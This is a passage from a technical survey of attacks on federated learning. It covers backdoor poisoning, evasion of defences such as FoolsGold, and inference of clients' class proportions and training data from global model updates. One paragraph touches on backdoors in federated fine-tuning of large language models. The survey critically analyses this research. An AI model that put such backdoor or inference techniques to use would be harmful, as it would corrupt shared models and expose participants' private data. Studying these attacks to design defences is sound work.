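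The advantage also faded quickly. In the imbalanced, mildly heterogeneous federation, the unprepared attack reached 57.71% in round 16. By round 21 it reached 64.44%, while the prepared versions reached 69.74% to 73.41%. Preparation thus helped the attacker about as much as waiting five more rounds. More preparation did not always help, since in round 16 the success rate in this federation fell from 69.29% to 62.15% as the prepared share rose from 5% to 20%.

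Some of the numbers are puzzling. Liu and colleagues made the global data imbalanced by keeping between 50 and 100% of each digit's examples, which leaves each class with roughly 7 to 13% of the total. It is surprising that such a mild imbalance cut the baseline from 95.80 to 15.46%, and that stronger heterogeneity then raised it to 48.70%. Preparing just 5% of clients also had a surprisingly large effect. With ten clients per round, those five clients would on average have supplied only five of the 100 updates before round 11. The result for 5% prepared clients in round 21 is 73.41 ± 14.73 in both imbalanced federations. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to match to two decimal places in both the mean and the spread, so at least one of these entries is probably a copying mistake.

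Because the imbalance was mild, it is hard to tell how much knowing the global distribution contributed. An attacker who assumed that all ten digits were equally common would have been at a chi-squared distance of only about 0.04 from the true mix. Liu and colleagues did not test such an attacker, so their results support training on well-mixed data before the attack but don't show that the attacker had to infer the mix.

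The distributed attack sometimes did better than the centralised one. With balanced data and strong heterogeneity, it reached 77.78% in round 11, more than the baseline and slightly more than the prepared attack with 5 or 10% of clients, but it had dropped to 11.78% by round 21. Comparisons between attacks that use different numbers of clients are hard to interpret. Lian and colleagues found this when they examined the claim that splitting a trigger makes a backdoor stronger. When they tuned both versions equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, depending partly on where the pieces lay in the image. Most of the reported advantage of distributed attacks came from having more attackers. The prepared attack has a similar advantage over its baseline, because it requires control of up to 20 clients instead of one. An attacker with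 20 clients might do better by sending poisoned updates from all of them, though Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming a single injection.

Liu and colleagues also tested the attack against defences, including FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients that repeatedly send similar updates. With balanced data and mild heterogeneity, the unprepared attack failed in round 11, while the prepared attack had success rates of 14%, 27% and 10% with 5%, 10% and 20% of clients prepared. They suggest that preparation makes honest updates more alike, so FoolsGold wrongly treats them as coordinated and reduces their weight. This may be right, but success did not rise steadily with the share of prepared clients, and it stayed far below the roughly 95% the attack achieves without FoolsGold. In later rounds, the distributed attack lasted longer than either the prepared or the unprepared attack.

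### Backdoors on rare inputs

Some backdoors work best when the attacker's data are unlike everyone else's. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced "edge-case" backdoors, which need no added trigger. The attacker trains the model to mislabel a small group of natural but unusual inputs. In one experiment, the attacker labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains aeroplanes but none in that airline's colours, so honest clients had no correctly labelled examples to counteract the error. In another experiment, the attacker labelled handwritten sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones.

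To test whether rarity was the reason, Wang and colleagues gave some honest clients the same unusual examples with correct labels. The attacker held all of these examples, half of them or a tenth. On all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients received more of the examples, though it remained fairly strong when the attacker held half. This is probably because honest training on those inputs erases the backdoor. Wang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much the weights must change in one way of constructing a backdoor. The bound rises as the backdoor inputs become more like ordinary ones.

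This can be consistent with the finding that attackers do better with data close to the global distribution, because the two studies measured different things. Zawad and colleagues compared class proportions, which an attacker can match exactly while filling the aeroplane or truck class with unusual pictures. Their attackers also trained on images with the trigger, which no honest client had.

Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of rare and ordinary examples in the attacker's data and found that the attack was weak when there were too few rare examples and also when there were only rare ones. Ordinary examples help the poisoned model stay accurate on inputs the backdoor doesn't target. An attacker would plausibly want these ordinary examples to match the global mix of classes, but Wang and colleagues did not vary their class proportions, so the experiment doesn't test this.

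An edge-case attacker could instead use knowledge of the global distribution to find inputs that honest clients lack. Wang and colleagues propose that the attacker use the model's internal representation of ordinary examples to estimate how common each input is, then keep the uncommon ones. Class proportions aren't enough for this because they don't provide information about the inputs themselves.

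### Heterogeneity in later studies

More recent experiments do not consistently support the finding that heterogeneity weakens backdoors. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 average success was 4.86% higher with heterogeneous clients ($\alpha = 0.5$) than with clients whose data were alike. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100. Two older attacks changed only modestly. Their own attack succeeded 83.33% of the time at the most heterogeneous setting, 80.00% at $\alpha = 1$ and 79.89% at the least heterogeneous one. (Their formula also counts test inputs that already belong to the target class, so these figures are higher than the usual measure would give.)

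The attack by Lai and colleagues shows why heterogeneous data can help an attacker. The attacker first trains a model with a backdoor and gives it to all the compromised clients. In every round, each of them sends an update that points from the current global model towards this backdoored model. Their updates therefore agree, while those of honest clients with very different data point in different directions and partly cancel. In ordinary data poisoning, each attacker trains on its own data, so the poisoned updates scatter as much as the honest ones and the advantage disappears. Assuming that the angles between updates follow a normal distribution, Lai and colleagues derive a minimum number of compromised clients that falls as honest updates scatter more. The measured effect was much smaller, a rise of about three points over the whole range of $\alpha$.

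Liu and colleagues' attacker also benefits when the honest updates add up to little. It tries to shrink each one by speeding up convergence, whereas Lai and colleagues' attacker relies on the updates pointing in different directions. These approaches need opposite conditions. Training on data with the global class mix should make the clients' updates more consistent overall, but an attacker who sends coordinated updates towards a fixed model would prefer the clients to stay inconsistent and has little need to know the global mix.

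Lai and colleagues also looked at individual clients, many of whom adapted the global model to their own data. Clients whose data resembled the compromised clients' data were more likely to have the backdoor. An attacker targeting a particular group, such as the customers of one bank, might therefore do better to match that group's data than the global distribution.

Heterogeneity can also help an attacker by making poisoned updates harder to detect. *Defending the Edge* (2025) tested a defence called FeRA against eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks succeeded on average 1.70% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.92% at 0.2, but 7.63% at 0.1, mainly because three attacks got through more often. In *FedGraph* (2026), which studies the federated fine-tuning of large language models, triggered attacks succeeded 61.82% of the time on average at $\alpha = 0.1$. The paper concludes that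 heterogeneity greatly amplifies backdoors, but its evidence for this is weak because success also stayed high when the clients' data were alike.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Zawad and colleagues' standard attacker supplies half the clients in every round, which under random selection would require control of about half of all clients. Liu and colleagues' attacker controls 5 to 20%. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that such shares are unrealistic when the clients are phones. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million devices to control a quarter of them. The attacker would have to buy or break into the devices, avoid detection and keep its code compatible with the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for an attacker who only alters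 training data, and 0.01% for one who alters updates directly. Studies of attacks on overall accuracy had assumed 20 to 50%.

These limits are informed estimates that Shejwalkar and colleagues based on surveys and discussions with experts, not counts of real attacks. They reflect the cost of taking over devices, which doesn't depend on the attacker's goal. The paper's other main finding, that simple defences are enough, covers only attacks on overall accuracy. With 0.1% of clients poisoning their data and no defence, accuracy on FEMNIST fell from 83.4% to 81.4%. A backdoor needs to change the model's behaviour on far fewer inputs, so it may succeed with an influence too small to affect overall accuracy.

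If 0.1% of clients were compromised, a round of 1,000 phones would include one on average, and with 50 phones per round, one would appear about every 20 rounds. Clean training by so few clients seems unlikely to speed up convergence noticeably, so Liu and colleagues' preparation looks impractical at that scale. A better match to the global class mix might still make each rare poisoned update more effective, but Zawad and colleagues' main comparisons don't test this, because half the clients in each round were malicious. The studies with smaller malicious shares used other strategies. Wang and colleagues planted edge-case backdoors with 0.5 to 1% of clients. With 0.5%, Lai and colleagues' coordinated attack gave 15% of honest clients a backdoor that worked more than 70% of the time, even with robust training.

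A backdoor's success depends on how often attackers take part as well as how many there are. When Zawad and colleagues made every client wait between selections, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 83% with a minimum wait of ten rounds and 23% with a minimum of 20. However, selecting 20 of 200 clients per round uses them all up after ten rounds, so the longer wait must have involved smaller rounds or some other change, which could itself have affected the result. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that standardises backdoor tests, found that realistic participation also exposes defence failures that earlier tests had missed. Lian and colleagues note that many studies report how many clients the attacker controls but not how many take part in each round.

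A single attacker makes up a larger share of the clients when only a few organisations train together. In a federation of 20 hospitals, one dishonest member is 5% of the clients, the smallest share that Liu and colleagues tested, and it can take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider poisoning unlikely in such federations because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. In their experiments, poisoned data had no effect on overall accuracy there, even without a defence, but they did not test backdoors.

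## Inferring class proportions from changes in the global model

While training honestly, an attacker can subtract one global model from the next to see how the weights moved during the round. With some examples of each class, it can estimate how each class moves the weights, and from this how much each class contributed to the change.

### A mixture of per-class changes

Suppose every selected client takes a single step using all its data. The global model then moves by

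$$w^{t+1} - w^t = \sum_c p(c)\, d_c, \qquad d_c = -\eta\, g_c(w^t),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the round's data, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_c$ is the average gradient over the round's examples of that class. The term $d_c$ is the change that a step on class $c$ alone would cause. The attacker knows the left-hand side and can estimate each $d_c$ by training copies of the old global model on its own examples, one class at a time. The only unknowns left are the class proportions, which must add up to one.

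Here is the calculation for the earlier federation of cats, dogs and birds, using three weights.

| Training data | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats only | +4 | −1 | −1 |
| Dogs only | −1 | +5 | −2 |
| Birds only | −1 | −2 | +6 |
| Observed global change | +2.00 | +0.56 | −0.44 |

Let $a$ be the share of cats. Dogs and birds together make up $1-a$, and both lower weight 1 by one, so $4a - (1-a) = 2$ and $a = 0.6$. If $b$ is the share of dogs, weight 2 gives $-0.6 + 5b - 2(0.4 - b) = 0.56$, so $b = 0.28$. That leaves 12% birds, and the change in weight 3 is consistent with these shares. A real network has far more weights than classes, and no mix of classes fits every weight change exactly, so the attacker looks for the mix that fits best.

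The estimated proportions are only as accurate as the per-class changes used to calculate them. If the attacker's cat examples were unusual and raised weight 1 by 5 instead of 4, the first two weights would give 50% cats, 29% dogs and 21% birds. The estimate for birds would be almost double the true share, even though only the change for cats was wrong.

The weights that lead into the network's final outputs carry the clearest signal, because a classifier has one output for each class. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, set out the reason. With the usual loss function, the gradient on a class's output is the probability the model gave that class, minus one if the example belongs to it. A training step therefore raises the output for an example's own class and lowers all the others. Each output usually also has a bias, a constant added to its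 score. After one full-batch step, the bias for class $c$ has changed by

$$\Delta b_c = \eta\,\big(p(c) - \bar P_c\big),$$

where $\bar P_c$ is the average probability that the old model gave to class $c$ across the round's data. Suppose an untrained model gives each of the three animals a probability of one third, and the learning rate is 0.1. With 60% cats in the data, the cat bias rises by 0.027, and with 12% birds the bird bias falls by 0.021. The attacker can read the proportions off by reversing the formula.

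Later in training, $\bar P_c$ is no longer the same for every class, and the attacker has to estimate it from its own examples. The update also contains less information about the class proportions. If the model gave every training example's correct class a probability of one, all the per-class gradients would be zero and the update would contain no such information. Zhu and colleagues describe a label-counting method whose accuracy falls sharply as the model improves, and a later method designed to avoid this.

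### Counting the clients that hold a class

*Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this principle in attacks that a single client can carry out. The attacker sees each global model but no individual updates, so secure aggregation does not stop it. It needs examples of every class it wants to study, about as many as an average client holds. It must also know roughly how many clients the server selects and how many labels a client typically has. If the attacker is selected, it must subtract its own contribution before making any comparison.

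The simplest attack tests whether a class is present in a round. On MNIST, training on a class raised the weights into its output by about 3.00 on average, and training on another class lowered them by about 0.25. If none of the selected clients holds the class, its weights only decrease. Ten clients with four labels each produce 40 decreases of 0.25, which the server averages over the ten clients to get −1.0. An observed change close to −1.0 means the class is probably absent, and a clearly higher one means at least one client holds it.

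The second attack estimates how many clients hold the class. Let the server select $K$ clients with $L$ labels each, let $u$ be the change from the class itself and $v$ the change from any other class, and let $G$ be the observed average change. If $x$ clients hold the class, then

$$x u + (KL - x)\,v = K G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{K\,(G - L v)}{u - v}.$$

With ten clients, four labels each, $u = 3.00$, $v = -0.25$ and $G = 0.3$, the answer is $10 \times (0.3 + 1)/3.25 = 4$. Four increases of 3.00 total 12 and 36 decreases of 0.25 total 9, which leaves 3, or 0.3 per client. The paper's first equation has the own-class change in both terms. This must be a misprint, because $x$ would then cancel out, and the solution printed beneath it has the correct form.

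Small errors in the attacker's assumptions change the count moderately. Assuming five labels per client instead of four gives 4.8 clients, and assuming an own-class change of 2 instead of 3 gives 5.8. More importantly, the formula estimates how many clients hold the class, not how many examples of it there are. Four clients holding the class make up 4 of the 40 client-label pairs, which is 10% of the data only if every client has about the same number of examples of each label it holds.

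Each weight into the output gives its own estimate of $x$. Wang and colleagues discard weights for which the other-class change is more than half the size of the own-class change, along with any that imply an impossible count, and average the estimates from the rest. If those estimates disagree too much, they abandon the attempt, which happened in fewer than 1% of rounds.

They tested the attacks with 100 clients, ten selected at random in each round. Every client had three to five main labels and a few examples of others, and made three passes over its data. The four tasks were to classify MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 images, seven facial expressions and seven types of skin lesion. Over 100 rounds, the attacker correctly judged whether a class was present 92 to 99% of the time, depending on the class and the network, and its count of clients was within one of the true number 91 to 100% of the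 time.

The first result is less impressive than it looks. If each of ten clients holds about four of ten labels, chosen at random, a given label is missing from all of them in only about 0.6% of rounds. An attacker who always answered "present" would be right more than 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the test was right when a class was absent, which is the harder part. The counts are better evidence, because always answering "four clients" would be within one of the true count about two thirds of the time, well below the 91 to 100% that the attack achieved.

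The count stayed fairly accurate when Wang and colleagues changed the training settings on MNIST. Its success rate fell to 82% with very small batches and to 87% with more local passes. When the server selected half of the 100 clients instead of a tenth, the count was within one client 88% of the time, down from 99%, but an error of one client matters less when 50 take part. The attack produced no count in 37% of rounds under the strongest setting for having clients upload only their largest weight changes, though its success rate in the other rounds stayed at about 95%.

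### Grouping classes by how often they occur

The third attack covers all of training so far. The attacker again trains the current global model on one class at a time, but does not compare the results with an observed update. Instead, for each class, the attacker divides the size of the own-class change by the size of the other-class change. Wang and colleagues found that this ratio is larger for rare classes than for common ones.

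Their mathematical explanation assumes that the features behind different classes are independent, so it is not a proof. The gradient formula suggests a simpler reason. A model trained on few birds gives them a low probability, so training it on a photograph of a cat hardly lowers the bird output. When it is trained on a bird, its prediction is uncertain and needs a large correction, and both effects raise the ratio.

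The attacker then groups classes with similar ratios. To test this, the researchers divided the classes into three groups with $Q$, $Q/4$ and $Q/5$ examples per class, and counted an attempt as successful only if the attacker recovered the groups exactly. Over 20 training runs for each combination of dataset and network, the attacker succeeded 90 to 95% of the time when the model was about 50% accurate, and 95 to 100% of the time late in training. This is surprising because, in the same experiments, the ratios differed obviously only once one class had about four times as many examples as another. The second and third groups differ by a factor of only 1.25, and the paper does not explain how the method separated them so reliably.

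Groups are much less informative than proportions, because an attacker who wanted to copy the global mix would know which classes to reduce but not by how much. But the method needs only a single global model, so a phone that takes part once could use it, whereas counting clients requires two successive models.

### Solving for all the proportions at once

Liu and colleagues, whose backdoor attack starts by matching the global class mix, estimate every proportion together. They treat the change in the global model as if it came from one central trainer with everyone's data. The attacker then looks for the class mix that would have produced this change:

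$$\hat p = \arg\min_{p}\; \Big\| \Delta w^t + \eta \sum_{\tau=0}^{t_{\text{loc}}-1} \sum_c p(c)\, g_c^a(w_a^{\tau}) \Big\|, \qquad \sum_c p(c) = 1.$$

Here $\Delta w^t$ is the observed change, $t_{\text{loc}}$ is the number of local steps and $g_c^a$ is the gradient on the attacker's own examples of class $c$. The simulated weights $w_a^\tau$ start at the old global model and change at each step.

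To estimate these gradients, the attacker adds public images or altered copies of its own images. Since more copies eventually add little, it stops once the gradient on the additions points in nearly the same direction as the current estimate, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. It then runs an evolutionary search, which starts with random class mixes and combines and alters them to make new ones. The search simulates training on each mix and keeps the mixes whose results are closest to the observed change. Accuracy stopped improving after about 400 evaluations, which took 4.20 seconds on a rented graphics processor. Calculating the gradients took another 0.11 seconds.

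Liu and colleagues chose this kind of search because they thought methods that use derivatives were unsuitable for the problem. But in their experiments each client took just one step, so the simulated change is a weighted sum of ten fixed vectors. Finding the weights is an ordinary least-squares problem, which standard methods solve almost instantly, and the search is therefore not a real obstacle to the attacker. Simulation matters more with several local steps, because each candidate mix then sends the model along a different path.

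They ran the inference in each of the first 30 rounds, in the same four MNIST federations as their backdoor tests, and measured the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true proportions. In all four, the estimate was much closer to the truth than the clients' own proportions were. Its accuracy stayed roughly the same from the early rounds until after the model began to converge, around round 20. It fluctuated more when clients differed strongly. The paper gives these results only as plots, so the exact errors are hard to state.

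A client's own class mix is an easy benchmark to beat when estimating the global mix. The table shows how far several estimates typically are from the true global mix, calculated for 100 equal-sized clients and ten classes, with the parameter $\alpha$ applied to each class. A "perfect reading" means knowing exactly which classes the ten selected clients hold.

| Guess | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
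|---|---|---|
| One client's own mix | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Perfect reading of one round | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Average of 30 perfect readings | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| All classes equal, balanced global data | 0 | 0 |
| All classes equal, imbalanced global data | about 0.06 | about 0.06 |

On these benchmarks, an attacker who assumed equal classes would typically estimate the global proportions better than one who inferred a single round's proportions without error. The inference could beat that assumption only if the attacker averaged over many rounds, as Liu and colleagues suggest, and the data were imbalanced. A federation in which one class made up half the data would be a better test.

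### Local steps, sampling and the attacker's own data

Liu and colleagues use one full-batch step, which removes one source of error, the gap between federated and central training within a round. They argue that more local training would do little harm because clients usually make only two to five passes over their data. But a client with 600 images and batches of 128 takes five steps per pass, or 25 steps in five passes. They did not test the estimator under those conditions.

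A model with one parameter shows what can go wrong. The parameter is the log-odds the model gives to "cat" rather than "dog". It starts at zero, and the step size is one. Client A has only cats, and client B has the same amount of data, half cats and half dogs, so the true share of cats is 75%. After one step, A's parameter is 0.5 and B's is still zero, so the average is 0.25. Training centrally on the pooled data would have moved the parameter by $p - 0.5$, where $p$ is the share of cats, so the attacker correctly infers 75%.

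After ten steps A has moved to 2.26, less than five times as far, because its model already predicts cats and so the later steps are smaller. The average is 1.13. An attacker who assumed ten equal steps would infer 61% cats, while one who simulated ten steps of central training, as Liu and colleagues do, would infer 78%, which is much better. But after 100 steps the simulation would give about 91%, because central training would have settled at 75%, while client A's model keeps moving towards certainty because its data contains no dogs. The error comes from heterogeneity and would disappear if both clients had the same mix.

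Attackers may be able to correct for part of this. Zhu and colleagues describe an extension by Dimitrov and colleagues for counting one client's labels after several local steps. It calculates the model's average predictions at the start and end of local training and assumes that they changed steadily in between. But that method uses an individual client's update, and a malicious client sees only the average of updates from many clients, whose models changed in different ways. Wang and colleagues' count fell no lower than 87% as local passes increased, so inference can still be useful after many local steps, at least for the coarser task of counting clients.

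Client sampling adds a separate error, as the table shows for rounds of ten clients. Averaging over rounds reduces this error, provided the server selects clients without favouring any. A federation of hospitals that all take part in every round has no sampling error.

The attacker also needs two successive global models. If the server sends the model only to selected clients and picks ten of 100 each round, a given client will be selected in two successive rounds only 1% of the time. An attacker with five clients would have at least one selected in each round about 17% of the time, and an attacker with 20 clients about 82%. Wang and colleagues let their observer download every global model, and Liu and colleagues run the inference in each of 30 rounds without discussing missed rounds. An attacker that misses rounds can still compare the models from before and after the gap, but the difference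 then combines several rounds of training.

Large federations of phones are not necessarily harder to observe. If one phone in a thousand is compromised and the server selects 1,000 per round, the attacker will have at least one phone in each of two successive rounds about 40% of the time. The class mix across 1,000 phones should also be close to the global one. But phones usually do many local steps between averages, so the first problem remains.

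The attacker's examples have to resemble everyone else's within each class. The extra images that Liu and colleagues gave their attacker came from the same collection as the honest clients' data, so they were probably as representative as a set of about 600 can be. An attacker whose photographs came from another country or another kind of camera would estimate the per-class changes incorrectly, as in the example of the unusual cats. More images of the same kind, or rotated copies, would not help.

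Finally, neither group tested more than ten classes. The attacker needs examples of every class, and the same error matters more when each class is small. With ten equally common classes, an error of one percentage point in every class gives a chi-squared distance of 0.01. With the 62 classes of FEMNIST, each with a share of about 1.6%, it would be 0.38. If a backdoor's success does depend on that distance, an estimate accurate enough for ten classes could be too rough for 62.

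### What a curious server can infer about one client

Most newer work on inferring class proportions assumes that the attacker runs the server and wants to learn about one client's data, such as how many of a hospital's scans show tumours. These attacks threaten privacy more than they help with poisoning, because a server operator who wanted to damage the model could alter it directly. They also need access that a malicious client lacks.

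In *Whispers of Data*, the server collects the target client's model in every round. Methods that read the output layer depend on how many examples the client has and how long it trains, which the server may not know. The attack therefore first estimates the size of the client's dataset. It trains simulated clients on auxiliary data and adjusts the amount of data until the length of their gradient matches the target's.

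It then simulates many clients of about that size, with different class mixes, and records each client's accuracy on test images of every class during training. Classes with few examples tend to have lower accuracy. A second network learns to predict the class mix from these records, and the server applies it to the target's record. The experiments used 1,200 simulated clients, 900 of them for training.

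On facial expressions with $\alpha = 0.5$, the absolute errors in the estimated proportions added up to 0.10 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.41 for Decaf, an earlier method that reads the output layer. On MNIST the two methods were close, at 0.08 and 0.09. When clients' data were nearly balanced, Decaf was slightly better on MNIST, although *Whispers of Data* claims to outperform it on every measure. The paper leaves attacks by clients to future work.

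*Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to graph neural networks, which learn from linked items such as scientific papers and their citations. The server stores each client's changes to the final layer over 50 rounds. It also simulates federations on auxiliary data, where each client's class mix is known, and trains a network to predict the mix from the sequence of changes. The auxiliary data were 20% of the original dataset, kept separate from the clients' data.

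When classes were split at random among the clients, the absolute errors summed to 0.09 to 0.23 across the four datasets. With synthetic auxiliary data they rose to 0.29 to 0.71, which is direct evidence that unrepresentative data weaken this kind of inference. When each client held a single class, the errors were 0.86 to 1.68 even with real auxiliary data, and random guessing did better on two of the datasets. Nakarmi and colleagues also ran EC-LDA, an attack in which the server tampers with the model before sending it out. It was almost perfect on every split, but clients could detect the tampering, which would also reduce the model's accuracy.

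A server can learn about a client's class mix without seeing any weights. In federated distillation, clients send their models' predictions on a shared public dataset, and the server averages these and sends them back for the clients to learn from. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, found that a model tends to favour the classes most common in its training data. One trained mostly on cats and trucks gave pictures of horses an average probability of 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck". In their method, the server chooses public images spread evenly over the classes and averages a client's predictions to estimate its class mix.

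On CIFAR-10 with ten clients and $\alpha = 1$, using the DS-FL framework, the estimated class proportions were off by an average of three percentage points, compared with eight for random guessing. The largest error for any class averaged ten points, compared with 20 for guessing. The estimates became less accurate as the clients' data became more skewed. The method relies on the model making mistakes, since a perfect classifier would give every class the same average on a balanced set of images, whatever its training data. In this experiment, the clients' models were only 46% accurate before they began to learn from one another.

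Federated distillation may also let a malicious client roughly estimate the global class proportions, because the server returns the averaged predictions to every client. The malicious client could average these over the public images in the same way. Shi and colleagues did not test this, and the clients' opposite biases might largely cancel in the average, especially when the global data are close to balanced.

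## Reconstructing training data to simulate the federation

An attacker who knows the class proportions knows what share of the federation's images show cats, but not what those images look like. An attacker who could also estimate the images could simulate the federation privately and test attacks on it. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) presents such an attack in three phases. The malicious clients first reconstruct approximate training examples from the global models they receive. They then use these examples to simulate the honest clients and the server, and look for the most damaging strategy. Finally, they use that strategy in the real federation. The aim is to make the global model worse at everything, not to plant a backdoor.

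These attackers know the server's learning rate and aggregation rule, the number of clients, the share selected per round and the total number of rounds. They don't see the honest clients' data or updates.

### Artificial examples from successive global models

The first phase uses gradient inversion, the search for artificial examples whose gradient resembles an observed one. In each round of this federation, every selected client computes a single gradient on one batch of its examples, and the server takes one step with the combined gradient. An attacker who receives the global model in round $s$ and again in round $t$ can therefore calculate the average combined gradient in between:

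$$\bar g = \frac{w^s - w^t}{\eta\,(t-s)}.$$

The attacker then creates $m$ random images $x_j$ with random labels, and adjusts both step by step to minimise

$$1 - \frac{\langle \nabla F(w^t),\, \bar g\rangle}{\|\nabla F(w^t)\|\,\|\bar g\|} + \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{TV}(x_j),$$

where $F$ is the model's average error on the artificial examples. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the last term penalises speckled images, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a gradient, so an attacker who didn't know the learning rate could run the same search.

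The method assumes that the model changes little between rounds $s$ and $t$. It treats all the steps in between as one and computes the artificial gradient at the newer model, although the honest clients computed theirs at older ones. In *AGIC*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2022) used a similar shortcut for clients that take several local steps. The shortcut worked well with a learning rate of 0.0001, but they advise against it at 0.01, the rate in most of the experiments by Li and colleagues. The gaps between $s$ and $t$ were short, however, because with 20 malicious clients out of 100 and ten selected per round, at least one attacker takes part in about 90% of rounds.

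The reconstructed images contain noise, so the attackers add similar noise to their own clean images and train a small network to restore the originals. They then pass the reconstructions through this network and pool the results with their own real images. Li and colleagues reconstructed 32 images per round for 100 rounds, which would give 3,200, but they refer to 50 batches, or 1,600 images, when describing the running time.

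Most research on gradient inversion assumes a curious server that sees each client's update. A malicious client sees only the combined result, which makes reconstruction harder because different sets of examples can have the same average gradient. For example, two images with gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3) have an average gradient of (2, 2), and so do two images with gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4). In these experiments ten clients each used 128 examples, so under plain averaging the attackers would see one gradient for 1,280 images. Xu and colleagues point out that local steps cause the same difficulty. If a client takes $T$ steps on batches of $B$ examples, the attacker has to recover $TB$ examples from an update that contains no more numbers than a single gradient.

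Robust aggregation also changes the reconstruction problem. Krum keeps a single update, so the change in the global model reflects only 128 examples, but they all come from one client, which could be one of the attackers. A weight-by-weight median may not be the gradient of any set of images. Li and colleagues do not examine how the server's rule affects the reconstruction.

The attackers have an easier goal than a curious server, because they only need examples that would change the model in roughly the same way as people's actual photographs. Li and colleagues show reconstructed digits that are easy to recognise, but they never measure how far the estimated distribution is from the true one. The only evidence of the estimate's quality is the success of the attack built on it.

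### Rehearsing the attack

In the second phase, simulated honest clients draw batches from the pool of examples and compute ordinary gradients. A simulated server combines these with the attackers' updates, using the real server's aggregation rule. The attackers use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, to learn a policy for choosing which updates to send. The reward for each attack step is the increase in the global model's error since the previous step. The rewards add up to the final error minus the starting error, so the attackers can learn to do less damage now if that leads to more later. The older attacks in the comparison choose the best move for the current round only.

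The attackers find a harmful direction by training the model to do worse on the pooled examples. The policy chooses only how many training steps to take and how much to scale the result, because choosing every weight of the update would give it far too many options to explore. A third setting, which limits how far the direction strays from an honest one, matters only for some defences. The policy takes as input the weights of the last hidden layer and the number of malicious clients in the round.

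Simulation lets the attackers train their policy for many rounds in the time one real round takes. One simulated round took about 0.05 seconds, while Li and colleagues assumed that a real round takes 72 seconds because the server has to wait for its clients. Against Krum, the policy trained for 80,000 simulated rounds during the first 400 real ones.

The malicious clients start the third phase, the attack, after round 100. Attacking earlier would distort the gradients they use to reconstruct the data. Waiting longer would give them a better estimate but leave fewer rounds to attack. From round 100 they use the latest version of the policy, which keeps training until round 400.

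### The cost of a wrong estimate

Li and colleagues also proved a bound on how much damage the attackers forgo by rehearsing on the wrong data. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected increase in the model's error when the attackers follow policy $\pi$ in the real federation for $H$ rounds. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the real federation and $\tilde\pi$ the best for the simulated one. Suppose the estimated distribution $\tilde P$ is within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the data $P_k$ of every honest client $k$. Then

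$$|J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi)| \le 2H\epsilon\delta\,\big[(L+L_v)L_z\eta + 2L\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of clients that are honest. The other constants limit how sharply things can change. $L$ limits how fast the error changes with the weights and the examples, $L_z$ how fast the gradient changes with the examples, and $L_v$ how fast the attackers' best possible future reward changes with the current weights.

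The proof tracks the error one round at a time. If an example is off by some distance, its gradient is off by at most $L_z$ times that distance. The attackers know their own data and need to guess only the honest clients' data, which supplies a fraction $\epsilon$ of the average. The next simulated model is therefore off by at most $\eta L_z\epsilon\delta$, and multiplying this by $L + L_v$ bounds the lost reward. The separate term $2L$ arises because the attackers also measure the model's error on the inaccurate examples. Reducing the malicious clients from 20 in 100 to 10 raises $\epsilon$ only from 0.8 to 0.9, but for small learning rates it raises the paper's limit on $L_v$ from $9L$ to $19L$.

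Li and colleagues conclude that with a small enough learning rate, of order $1/\sqrt H$, the loss grows only with the square root of the horizon $H$. This doesn't follow from the printed bound, because the term $2L$ doesn't depend on the learning rate and so contributes an amount proportional to $H$. The problem looks repairable. The rewards add up to the final error minus the starting error, so measuring on the wrong examples should matter only at the beginning and the end.

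The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The error must be strongly convex in the weights, meaning it forms a bowl with a single lowest point, and a neural network's error doesn't. The server must take a plain average and select all the clients in every round, and each client must hold the same amount of data and use one example at a time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the main experiments, which used neural networks, robust aggregation, 10% of clients per round and batches of 128. Two of the assumptions also conflict unless the weights stay within a limited region, because $L$ caps the steepness of the error, while a strongly convex error gets steeper without limit as the weights move away from the lowest point. These attackers are trying to push the weights in that direction. The theorem is best read as an account of which factors matter, because it cannot predict how much a real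 attacker would lose.

When clients' data differ, the simulation is inexact even if the attackers know the global data distribution exactly. They simulate every honest client with the same mixture, so $\delta$ must be at least as large as the distance from that mixture to each client's own data. Suppose clients A, B and C from the earlier example are the honest clients and hold equal amounts of data. The global mixture is then 37% cats, 30% dogs and 33% birds. If we compare only the class proportions and treat all classes as one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance from the global mixture is 0.53 to client A, 0.40 to B and 0.57 to C, so $\delta$ is at least 0.57.

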